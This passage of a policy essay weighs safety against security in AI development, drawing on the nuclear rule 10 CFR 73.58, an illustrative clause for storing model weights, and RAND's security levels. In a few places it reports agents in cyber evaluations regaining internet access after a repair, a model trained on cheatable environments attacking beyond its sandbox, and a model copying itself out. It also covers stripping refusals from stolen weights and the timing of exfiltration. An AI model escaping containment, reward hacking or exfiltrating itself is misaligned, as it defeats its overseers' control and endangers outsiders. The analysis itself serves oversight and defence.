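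That daily chance of an attack can change suddenly. Menon and Vidalis point out that it depends on circumstances such as whether the flaw is publicly known, so past data is a poor guide. A developer could reasonably begin a ten-day test and abandon it on the third day if someone publishes the flaw. It might also avoid the choice by switching off the affected function until testing ends, if users can manage without it.

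OpenAI's experience in early July shows how a quick repair can fail to contain agents. On 4 July, heavy activity by its agents caused an outage in an internal software service that the test environments used. The next day the security team opened an incident, and it then blocked the known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations then resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access by another route and rebuilt their message board. The repair fixed the faults that staff knew about, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications for containment. It could have kept the evaluations paused while a supervised agent tried to break out of the rebuilt environment, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. The test might not have found the new route, but the delay would have held up only research, since no customer depended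 on the evaluations.

Anthropic took the opposite approach. By spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious incidents, and an experiment gives that some support. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and it became more willing than the company's released models to attack systems outside its simulated sandbox. The experiment shows that faulty environments can be dangerous, but it did not measure how many incidents the freeze prevented.

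In the same month as the freeze, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and retiring old infrastructure. It could do both because the training tasks were largely separate from the computers that ran them, so one team could leave the tasks unchanged while another changed the machines. A developer that can't separate tasks from machines will find it harder to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour comes from the training or from a security update.

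Menon and Vidalis list a related conflict over what to do during an attack. Security staff may want to isolate or turn off an affected computer, but a system that people depend on may need to fail gradually instead of stopping at once. Under OpenAI's new procedure for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That suits a research evaluation, but a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans would need a backup ready before it adopted the same rule.

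### What better design can resolve

Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, which means using several overlapping layers of protection. A developer that settles a conflict in favour of safety adds another layer for security, and vice versa. For example, a hospital that keeps an unpatched program running while it tests an update might disconnect that program from the internet. Menon and Vidalis had not yet tried the approach in a case study. The July incidents lend it some support, because an additional layer, such as live monitoring, could have limited the damage in each one.

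An extra layer of protection resolves a conflict completely only if it leaves the original purpose intact. Closing the internet connection in Anthropic's tests would have met this condition, because the tests were never supposed to have one. A monitor that stops an agent from attacking strangers also doesn't interfere with a test of how well it attacks the intended target. Shortening the wait for safety testing would ease the conflict over patches, and a developer can often do this with more staff and better automated tests.

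These improvements take time and money, so a budget decision can look like a conflict between safety and security. OpenAI said its first emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Both companies gave up speed, but neither had to accept a less safe model to get a more secure one.

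Other conflicts remain however much a developer spends. Once a classifier has made the best use of the reliable features in an image, it can become more accurate on ordinary images only by using features that an attacker can alter. Vetting can improve, but as long as it is imperfect, giving more genuine defenders access to a powerful cyber tool will also give some attackers access. Evaluators can build better simulations, but a simulation that can't harm outsiders will always differ in that respect from the real internet.

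AISI now faces this last choice. It used to give agents internet access routinely in its cyber tests, partly so that they could download tools. It now requires evaluators to justify that access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Those controls should allow many realistic tests to go ahead safely. For the rest, AISI will have to decide whether what a test might reveal is worth the risk to people who never agreed to take part.

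## Writing one requirement that covers both

Since 2010, American nuclear power plants have had to consider both safety and security, and look for conflicts between them, before making a change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces this joint requirement under 10 CFR 73.58 (section 73.58 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a rule of fewer than 200 words. AI laws and company policies contain only parts of such a duty, so the nuclear rule is a natural starting point for drafting one.

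### What 10 CFR 73.58 requires

The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009) binds every company licensed to operate a nuclear power reactor. It originally covered licences under parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations. In March 2026 the NRC amended the text in the Code of Federal Regulations to add licences under part 53, its new framework for advanced reactors.

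The central duty is to "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security" before changing the plant's configuration, conditions or security. The assessment must also cover the site's emergency plan. The duty applies to engineering and security changes alike, so an engineer has to consider the guards before moving a pipe, and a security manager has to consider the fire crew before adding a fence.

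The rule covers planned changes and "emergent" ones, meaning work that comes up unexpectedly. Its examples include physical modifications, new procedures, maintenance, restrictions on access, and changes to what operators do or where guards stand. The list is open, so a plant has the same duty for changes that aren't on it.

If a plant's operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take compensatory or mitigating action so that the plant still meets the NRC's other safety and security requirements. The rule doesn't set its own level of acceptable risk. An operator that wilfully breaks the rule may face criminal penalties.

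Suppose a maintenance team wants to park a large trailer inside the fence for two weeks. The NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015), a guide to complying with the rule, warns that trailers can make intruders harder to detect or slow the guards' response. The team therefore has to tell the security staff before the trailer arrives. If the trailer would hide a stretch of fence from a camera, the plant can park it elsewhere or post a guard at that stretch until the trailer leaves. The guide also gives an example of a security measure that could compromise safety. Password protection on the devices that operators use to shut down the plant could delay them in an accident.

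Plants may follow the guide or comply in another way. The guide recommends that people who know the security programme review changes in 13 areas, from chemistry to fire protection. It also lists 16 questions for screening a proposed change. If the answer to any of them is yes, the plant may need a compensatory measure. A separate NRC rule requires plants to review their security programmes at least every 24 months, including how well they manage conflicts with safety.

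### Why the NRC adopted the rule

The NRC had warned plants about the problem a quarter of a century earlier. Its notice *Impact of Security Practices on Safe Operations* (1983) described a staff committee's visits to five plants. The committee did not find that security measures had significantly affected safety there, but it saw how they could. In an emergency, operators might be unable to get through a locked door quickly if the computerised access system failed or they made a mistake using it. The committee also noted that plants could end up with security plans that contradicted their emergency procedures if they developed, reviewed and audited the two separately.

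The notice suggested remedies such as backup keys, training each group of staff in the other's work, and having managers review all the plans together. It also discouraged two security features that the NRC did not require but had encouraged some plants to adopt. These were an entry code that each person had to type in and an "anti-passback" control, which could shut out an operator after a mistake or malfunction. Plants did not have to act on the notice.

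After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen security, which led to more patrols, more barriers and tighter control over who could enter. In 2003 it published a petition from two campaign groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. The groups wanted plants to check whether any proposed change, test or experiment would weaken protection against sabotage and, if so, to get the NRC's permission before going ahead.

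The NRC accepted part of this request. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the notice that adopted the rule, requires plants to make the check but not to ask for permission. It also extends the check to security measures that might harm safety, which the petition had not covered. In the notice, the NRC also justifies the rule on the grounds that more complex security could increase the number of harmful interactions with safety, and that events at plants had shown that poorly assessed changes could cause harm. The NRC had described those events in *Managing the Safety/Security Interface*, which its list of *Information Notices* dates to 30 December 2005.

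The NRC acknowledged that the rule made explicit what its regulations already implied. A plant whose fence blocked its fire crew, for example, was already breaking a safety rule. But the earlier regulations had not explicitly required safety and security staff to tell each other about changes and their timing, so a plant might not discover a conflict until it had broken one of the separate rules.

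The industry mainly worried that the rule would force plants to set up broad new programmes when they already had procedures for controlling changes. The NRC replied that it expected plants to use existing procedures as much as possible, and that they did not have to assess every day-to-day activity separately if their ordinary work procedures prevented conflicts as far as practicable. It also did not require plants to document their assessments, because paperwork might delay necessary work. These concessions made the rule easier to follow, but two of them caused difficulties later.

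### How the rule has worked

Many industries let companies make minor changes without asking the regulator, and section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations does this for nuclear plants. The guidance on that section exempts low-risk maintenance and temporary modifications expected to last less than 90 days. According to *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, an NRC staff review of June 2014, inspections showed that plants using the section 50.59 process to look for conflicts between safety and security could miss some of them. A short job, such as the two-week trailer, could be excluded at the first step, before anyone had considered its effect on security.

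The joint rule has no 90-day exception. The gap arose because plants, with the NRC's encouragement, relied on an existing procedure that had an exception written for a different purpose. The NRC revised its guide in 2015 to make clear that a plant must address a short job's effects on security before the job begins, through the section 50.59 process or another one. An AI developer that adapts the rule by adding a conflict check to its ordinary process for approving software changes will likewise inherit that process's exemptions, perhaps for tests or urgent repairs.

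A second staff review, *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2025), found no known problems with the guide and planned no update. This is only weak evidence that the rule prevents conflicts, because the review assessed the guide and not how well plants had followed it. The decision not to require documentation also makes the rule's benefits harder to measure. If a security officer spots a problem with a trailer and the maintenance team parks it somewhere else, the conflict may go unrecorded, so inspectors are more likely to learn of the conflicts that plants missed than of those they prevented.

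The guide's 16 screening questions also suggest that a two-way duty can become lopsided in practice. The first eight are mainly about harm to security, such as whether a change would help an attacker work faster. The question about passwords that delay an emergency shutdown comes fourteenth. The guide tells plants to assess how security changes affect safety, but someone who used only the first page of questions would mostly be checking for harm to security.

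### The June 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a wide revision of its security rules, in response to an executive order from President Trump. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the existing regulations reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The proposal would replace many detailed instructions with broader performance goals. NRC (2026) estimates that the revision would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The public had until 27 July to comment.

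The proposal's summary of its main changes mentions access to plants, cybersecurity, sensitive information, incident notifications and training. It doesn't mention 10 CFR 73.58, but that rule's wording could still change. Even if the wording stayed the same, the rule could require less than it does now, because a plant has to compensate for a conflict only as far as it must to keep meeting the NRC's other regulations. For example, if the NRC required fewer guards, a change that left a plant with fewer guards might no longer need a compensatory measure.

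UCS, one of the groups behind the original petition, argues that the proposal would weaken security substantially. According to its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the aim is simply to save reactor owners money. UCS has long campaigned for stronger security at nuclear plants. The NRC maintains that safety and security would still be adequately protected. Either way, a joint requirement can't make up for weak safety or security standards elsewhere.

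### Coordinating safety and cybersecurity in control systems

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards, has a more specialised one for nuclear plants. *Nuclear power plants* (IEC 62859, published in 2016 and amended in 2019) covers the digital systems that monitor a plant and control its equipment. Engineers originally designed monitoring and control systems for safety, often as stand-alone equipment without digital parts. As plants connected such systems to networks, they also had to meet cybersecurity requirements.

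According to the IEC's summary, the standard has three aims: to build cybersecurity into systems designed mainly for safety, to avoid conflicts between the two, and to help engineers find measures that serve both. The last aim goes further than the NRC's rule, which requires plants only to look for adverse effects. A plant could comply with 10 CFR 73.58 by approving two separate measures that do not interfere with each other, without noticing that a single cheaper measure would have served both purposes.

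IEC 62859 also applies earlier than the NRC's rule. The NRC's rule takes effect when the operator of a working plant wants to change something, so it doesn't cover a conflict that designers built in from the start. The IEC standard covers a control system from its first requirements through design, testing, operation, modification and decommissioning. It is meant for designers and suppliers as well as operators. Its clauses cover the plant's overall architecture, individual systems, and the organisation of staff, including coordination between safety and cybersecurity teams.

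Several of its technical topics apply almost directly to AI models, including who can log in to control-room equipment, how to modify software, what to record, how to use encryption and how to keep a system available. Each could produce a conflict between safety and security. For example, encryption makes a signal harder to forge, but it may delay the signal, or stop it if a key expires.

However, the standard's definition of cybersecurity would need to change for AI. It covers malicious disclosure of information that could help someone cause an accident, an unsafe situation or a loss of plant performance. A stolen model can harm people elsewhere while the developer's own service keeps running normally. An AI standard would therefore have to treat theft as a harm to prevent, whether or not it endangers the original system.

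IEC standards are recommendations for international use, and the IEC does not certify compliance with them. A plant that follows IEC 62859 still has to satisfy its national regulator.

### The parts of a joint requirement

A joint requirement needs a trigger, so that people know when it applies, and an assessment of how safety and security measures affect each other. It also needs a rule for handling conflicts, someone with the authority to decide, and a record that others can check. The NRC's rule is strong on the trigger and the assessment but is less specific about the rest.

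| Part | What 10 CFR 73.58 provides | What an AI drafter would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any planned or unexpected change to the plant or its security | Whether to include the original design, and how to treat routine operations |
| Two-way assessment | Effects on both safety and security, in words or numbers | How to estimate rare faults and thefts from little data |
| Conflict rule | Tell the appropriate staff and compensate, so that the plant still meets its other requirements | What to do if no option meets both requirements |
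| Decision-maker | Nobody named | Who decides when the two teams disagree |
| Record | None required | What to write down, and who may read it |

The NRC's conflict rule works well when a plant can abandon a change. If no compensatory measure makes the trailer acceptable, the trailer stays outside. The rule is less useful when doing nothing is also dangerous. After a storm damages a security gate, leaving it open may let in intruders and sealing it may trap staff. The rule requires the plant to maintain both safety and security, but sets no priority between them for cases where the plant can't do both. AI developers could face similar choices, such as when a security flaw appears in a service hospitals are using.

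Naming a decision-maker matters because safety and security teams usually answer for different results, the safety team for a hospital losing its model and the security team for a theft. If neither team can overrule the other, whoever controls the computers at the time may make the decision.

### An example: backup copies of weights

Suppose that several hospitals depend on one AI model and that the developer is deciding how many copies of the weights to keep. Each year, any given copy has a 1% chance of being lost through a fault and a 2% chance of being stolen. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every loss and theft is independent of the others. With n copies:

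chance of losing every copy = 0.01ⁿ

chance that someone steals at least one copy = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 5.88% |

Now suppose that two teams of officials each write a clause, without consulting each other.

For example, a safety clause could require a developer to keep the yearly chance of losing every copy of the weights below 0.05%, and a security clause could require the developer to keep the yearly chance that someone steals a copy below 3%.

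Each clause is reasonable by itself, but the developer can't satisfy both with identical copies, because having one copy breaks the safety clause and having two or more breaks the security clause.

Vaguer wording would hide the problem without solving it. If the clauses required the developer to make each risk "as low as possible", meeting the safety clause would always require another copy, and meeting the security clause would always require fewer. The developer would probably satisfy whichever clause an inspector was more likely to check.

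The conflict comes partly from the choice of limits. If the security limit were 4% instead of 3%, two copies would satisfy both clauses. If officials had set the two limits together, they might have noticed this and asked whether the 3% limit was worth the trouble.

The developer could also make the copies different. Suppose it encrypts the backup and stores the key elsewhere, so that a thief who takes the backup usually can't use it. The chance that someone steals a usable backup falls from 2% to 0.5%. But the key can also go missing, so the chance of losing the backup rises from 1% to 2%. The totals are then:

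chance of losing both copies = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

chance that someone steals a usable copy = 1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 2.49%

Both are within the limits. A developer could also find this solution under separate clauses, but neither clause would require the developer to look for it. A compensatory measure also needs its own assessment. The encryption doubles the risk of losing the backup, which is acceptable here but would not be if the key were much easier to lose.

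A joint clause could replace the two separate ones:

> **Illustrative joint clause (not part of any law)**
>
> 1. This clause applies when a developer first decides how to store a model's weights, and before it adds, moves or deletes a copy or changes who can access one, even temporarily.
> 2. The developer must estimate how each option would affect the yearly chance of losing every copy and the yearly chance that someone steals a usable copy.
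> 3. If an option would increase either chance, the developer must look for a compensatory measure and assess it in the same way.
> 4. The developer must keep the yearly chance of losing every copy below 0.05% and the yearly chance of theft below 3%. If no available option meets both limits, the developer must report this to the regulator, which will decide which option does the least harm overall.
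> 5. A named executive who manages neither the safety team nor the security team must approve the decision.
> 6. The developer must record its estimates, the options it considered and the reasons for its choice, store this record securely, and show it to the regulator on request.
> 7. If waiting would put people in immediate danger, the developer may act first but must then complete the assessment within three days.

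The first paragraph includes the word "temporarily" because of the NRC's experience with short jobs. An engineer may copy the weights to another machine for an afternoon's test, and that is long enough for a thief to steal them.

The trigger still has to leave out some routine work. A developer may run a popular model on many machines, each of which needs access to the weights, and it would be unreasonable to require a separate assessment every time one starts up. The developer could instead follow the NRC's approach to day-to-day work by assessing its procedure for starting machines once and reassessing it whenever the procedure changes.

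The fourth paragraph keeps a separate limit for each risk, so the developer can't excuse a high risk of theft by pointing to a very low risk of loss. The regulator weighs one against the other only if no option meets both limits. Suppose encryption were unavailable and the regulator had to choose the number of identical copies. A second copy reduces the chance of total loss by 0.99 percentage points and increases the chance of theft by 1.96 points, so it is worth keeping if losing the model would be more than about twice as bad as a theft. A third copy reduces the chance of total loss by 0.0099 points and increases the chance of theft by 1.92 points, so it is worth keeping only if losing the model would be more than about 194 times as bad as a theft.

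The regulator might well choose two copies for a model that reads scans and has few harmful uses. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one copy would be better, even if losing that copy meant months of retraining. A general rule about the number of copies would be wrong for one of these models.

Real risks are rarely independent, which affects the calculations for both loss and theft. If the developer's backup software copies every deletion automatically, one mistaken command can destroy all the copies. A 0.1% yearly chance of such a mistake would break the safety limit however many copies there were. If the same stolen password opens every store, a second copy adds little to the risk of theft, because a thief who can reach one copy can already reach the other. The clause therefore covers the developer's actual arrangements as well as the number of copies.

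The percentages in the clause also look more precise than anyone could justify. A regulator might do better to replace the theft limit with a design basis threat, which is a description of the attacker to defend against, as used in nuclear regulation. The developer would then have to show that every copy, including the backup, could withstand that attacker. The rest of the clause could stay the same.

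### The case for separate requirements

Safety and security call for different skills. An engineer who estimates how often a disk fails may know little about how criminals steal passwords, and a single official who drafts both sets of rules may get one wrong. This is a good reason for specialists on each side to write their own part. A joint clause allows that and requires them to show each other their work before a change goes ahead. The NRC's guide likewise asks plants to involve people who know each programme, and the NRC committee of 1983 found less potential for conflict where operators and guards understood each other's jobs.

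Separate clauses also make it clear who is responsible. If someone steals a backup copy, a security clause lets the regulator hold the security team to account. Under a joint clause, the security team can say that the safety team wanted the backup, and the safety team can say that security should have protected it. A named executive and a written record would make it harder to shift blame this way. The NRC's rule requires neither, so copying its wording unchanged would leave this weakness in place.

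Qi and colleagues warn that merging safety and security could lead people to neglect one of them. The NRC's screening questions give this concern some support, since the formal duty treats the two equally but the questions are mostly about security. In an AI company the imbalance could go either way. A company that has just had a break-in may accept almost any restriction on its safety researchers, while one that wants hospitals to trust its service may keep too many backups. Separate limits within the joint clause protect against the worst of this, but only for risks that someone has thought to limit.

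A harder problem is that a joint requirement gives companies new excuses. Suppose a developer wants to keep outside evaluators away because their findings might embarrass it. Refusing them would violate a rule that requires access, but under a joint clause the developer can claim that its assessment found a serious risk to the weights. The regulator can ask to see the assessment, but the developer will have made the estimates itself and will know far more about its own systems. It helps to require the developer to look for a compensatory measure, such as having the evaluators work on its premises. Still, a regulator without its own experts will struggle to tell whether a claimed conflict is real. Where that is likely, a firm minimum requirement on access is safer than a duty to weigh the two aims.

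The remaining objection is cost, and there is little evidence about it. The NRC concluded in 2009 that its rule was a substantial improvement in safety that justified its cost, but it had also kept that cost low by relying on existing procedures. The case studies that Kolb and colleagues reviewed were mostly too small to show what a thorough approach to joint engineering would cost a large organisation. Joint reviews take up specialists' time, but a developer has to weigh that against the cost of undoing a measure that turns out to block another, which is often higher once the measure is in place.

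On balance, the best approach is to keep separate requirements for matters that affect only one aim and add a joint requirement for changes that may affect both. The NRC's regulations work this way, and the NRC describes 10 CFR 73.58 as an addition to its other requirements for assessing changes. An AI law could do the same by leaving most of its safety and security clauses alone and adding one that governs changes. It would need to rewrite existing clauses only where they set limits that developers cannot meet together, as with the backup copies.

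### One regulator or two

A joint requirement is easier to enforce if a single regulator oversees both safety and security, because that regulator can see the whole assessment and settle conflicts without negotiating with another agency. With two regulators, one might order a developer to add a backup and the other might order the developer to remove it.

A single regulator may still oversee safety and security separately. The NRC regulates both at American nuclear plants, but for a time it treated its safety and security findings separately when deciding how much extra inspection a plant needed. It later combined them to get a fuller view of each plant's performance, according to *NRC Completes Reintegration Of Security Into Reactor Oversight Process Assessments*, a notice reposted by TMIA, a group that monitors the Three Mile Island plant. Combining the findings can reveal a plant with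 moderate problems in both fields, which might not stand out in either field alone.

Merging the specialists themselves carries a different risk, that the regulator will lose security expertise. After the 2001 attacks, the NRC created an office for security and emergency response, which was responsible for the guide to 10 CFR 73.58. UCS reports that the NRC recently eliminated the office, and Lyman regards this as a return to complacency about terrorism. The NRC may keep the same expertise elsewhere in the agency, but if it doesn't, it could have nobody qualified to check the security half of a plant's assessment.

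INSAG-24, the IAEA's 2010 report on nuclear safety and security, allows for states with one authority or several, and says separate authorities should coordinate closely. The IAEA itself has separate advisory groups for safety (INSAG, which wrote the 2010 report) and security (AdSec). In 2023 the two groups published a joint report, *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*. Separate bodies can therefore produce joint guidance, although agreeing on general advice is easier than deciding a particular case under time pressure.

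The European Commission's AI Office oversees both the safety and the security duties of the most capable general-purpose models, so it could apply a joint requirement without a new institution. The British government, by contrast, has treated the cyber security of AI separately from wider questions of safety. A country with that division doesn't have to merge its agencies before applying a joint requirement. In the backup example, the encrypted copy met both limits, so two regulators could each have approved it without consulting the other. They would have needed to agree only if no option had met both limits. For such cases, a law could give the two regulators a fixed time to reach a joint decision and name a minister or court to decide if they failed.

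## How model weights differ from a fixed installation

A nuclear plant is a fixed installation, so its hazard stays at one known site. The NRC's joint rule relies on this because it governs the changes an operator makes at that site. Model weights are files, and a thief can copy them to another country while the originals stay in the developer's data centre. Some plant rules would work for weights almost unchanged, but others would need substitutes.

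### Six differences

| Property | Nuclear plant | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One site, known to the regulator | Any computer with enough storage |
| Whether taking it leaves a gap | Nobody can carry off a reactor, and stolen fuel leaves an empty place | No gap, because the original stays where it was |
| Detecting a loss | Staff can see damage or count what remains | Staff can look only for signs of copying, such as unusual traffic |
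| Recall | Police can recover stolen fuel and check the amount | Police can seize a copy but can't show that it was the only one |
| Safeguards after a theft | The operator keeps its walls, guards and emergency systems | The developer keeps its filters and monitoring, and the thief gets only the trained refusals |
| What a regulator can inspect or shut down | The reactor, its staff and its records | The developer's copies, staff and service, but not the thief's copy |

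Theft of model weights is hard to detect because the developer still has the same file after someone copies it, and its service runs as before. The developer has to notice the copying while it happens or find traces of it later. RAND (2024), a study of how developers can protect weights, warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The absence of publicly known thefts by states is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

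RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

### Why safety duties depend on holding the weights

These differences undermine any safety rule that assumes the developer controls the model:

1. Plant rules bind a site and the company that operates it.
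2. A copy of the weights works without the developer's site or staff.
3. A thief can discard every safeguard.
4. Therefore, a safety duty that a developer meets by controlling its model protects people only while nobody else has a working copy.

The NRC's rule illustrates the first premise because it applies to companies licensed to operate reactors. The IAEA report on safety and security likewise covers measures at or near a plant that the operator controls, and leaves other off-site security to the state. This division works because a reactor accident starts at the reactor, even if the radiation later spreads elsewhere.

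For the second premise, RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The other is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

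The third premise holds because further training can remove the refusals, the only safeguards that are copied with the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment that compromised models' safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That experiment used older models, and a larger model would probably cost more to alter. But a thief might not have to alter anything. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack built-in safeguards, for evaluations and research.

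The conclusion applies only to safety duties that rely on filters, monitoring or control over who can use the model, whether to prevent misuse or to stop the model from acting outside its permission. But if a developer removed dangerous material from the training data, the stolen copy would lack that knowledge too, at least until the thief supplied it. A theft also wouldn't make the model less accurate for the hospitals that already use it.

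AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a shift towards safety claims that depend on safeguards. A theft can invalidate those claims, whereas a claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm still holds after the model is stolen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with its safeguards has a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to a serious attack, that a stolen copy without them has a 10% chance, and that thieves have a 4% chance each year of taking a copy. If any theft happens at the start of the year, the total risk is roughly:

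first year: 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.88%

fifth year: 0.96⁵ × 0.5% + (1 − 0.96⁵) × 10% = 2.25%

The risk rises over time, even though the model and its protection stay the same, because a thief who steals a copy of the weights can keep it. By the fifth year, there is an 18.5% chance that a thief has a copy. Even perfect safeguards on the developer's own service would still leave that year's risk at 1.85%. A plant operator can restore the plant's earlier protection by repairing a fence after a break-in, but a developer that repairs its network after a theft protects only the weights that have not been stolen.

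### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Weights do have one physical property that helps defenders, which is their size. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the time to send it depends on the connection:

at 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

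at 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A developer can therefore make theft much slower by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes keeping the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware would cap the data leaving the enclave, so an intruder who took over the software still couldn't raise the cap.

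The cap also has to leave enough bandwidth for the model's answers. An English word and the space after it take about six bytes, or 48 bits, so one megabit a second carries about 21,000 words a second, enough for about 2,000 simultaneous users receiving ten words a second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 480 megabits a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the whole file in under five hours. If the service were divided among 100 enclaves, a thief who broke into one would need about 19 days, but a thief who broke into all 100 could copy a different part of the file from each and still finish in under five hours.

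This may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about limiting output. Some thought it was incredibly useful and need not interfere much with legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely disrupt that use. The first view is more plausible for a model that only a developer's own staff use, and the second for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send.

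A cap also gives defenders only as much time as it takes to send the file, so 93 days isn't long enough if an intrusion goes unnoticed for years. To make the transfer last two years, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 127 kilobits a second. A thief might then compress the weights to half a byte per parameter and finish in one year, with a slightly worse model. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. The draft also requires guarded entrances and at least two vetted people in the most sensitive areas.

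Some of these measures could weaken safety. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. A monitor outside the enclave could then no longer check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so the developer would need to run the monitor inside. The cap would also slow the developer's own transfers. If a hospital's model failed at one site and the only other copy was in a capped enclave elsewhere, staff couldn't send the weights over the network in time. The draft requires staff to move large files on encrypted drives instead, so the developer would need to put a second copy in place before the first one failed.

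### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | A log of who uses sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | No weights on laptops or other local devices |
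| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

To decide which measures belonged at each level, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assigned defences against each method to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1, then made adjustments after further discussion. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that can stop every criminal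 may therefore have no defence against some methods available to a state.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some considered unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict with interfaces that let people work with the weights without being able to copy them. That would also help researchers who study a model for hidden faults.

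RAND describes the levels as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard. A company with strong network security but weak protection against bribery can't reach SL4, because a thief needs only one route. The levels also rank human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it, partly because defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such a model.

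### Where developers stand

No public audit shows which level each developer has reached, so the available accounts are individual judgements. Belfield wrote in September 2024, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that no company had reached SL3. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4, but added that nobody had stated this publicly. The latest account, from Attack Surface AI, discusses events up to spring 2026 and puts the developers at roughly SL3.

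That would make them resistant to criminals but not to states. Attack Surface AI notes that some developers have adopted individual SL4 measures. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described limits on outgoing data, although Anthropic enforced them at the network level and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group used the model but isn't reported to have taken the weights. Still, the incident is a reason to doubt that even SL3 was securely in place, because SL3 covers insiders and requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company.

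Companies' published commitments are too vague to settle the matter. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection "generally aligned" with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. According to AI Lab Watch, the framework reserves roughly SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the framework doesn't specify the measures for each level, because Google DeepMind expects them to change substantially. That is a fair reason not to fix every detail years ahead, but outsiders can't check whether a level has been met without knowing which measures it currently includes.

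In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and has focused on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. According to the draft, OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. The strongest protection could therefore arrive after the first models that need it, even if the task force meets its target.

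Waiting for SL5 also has a drawback. AI Lab Watch considers SL3 appropriate for the models it was discussing, mainly to keep criminals from stealing and publishing them, although it thinks real assurance would require SL5. It advises even a safety-focused developer against adopting SL5 on its own, partly because less careful competitors would put pressure on it. A rule covering all frontier developers would reduce that problem, at least within the country that made it.

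### Running a large model still takes a data centre

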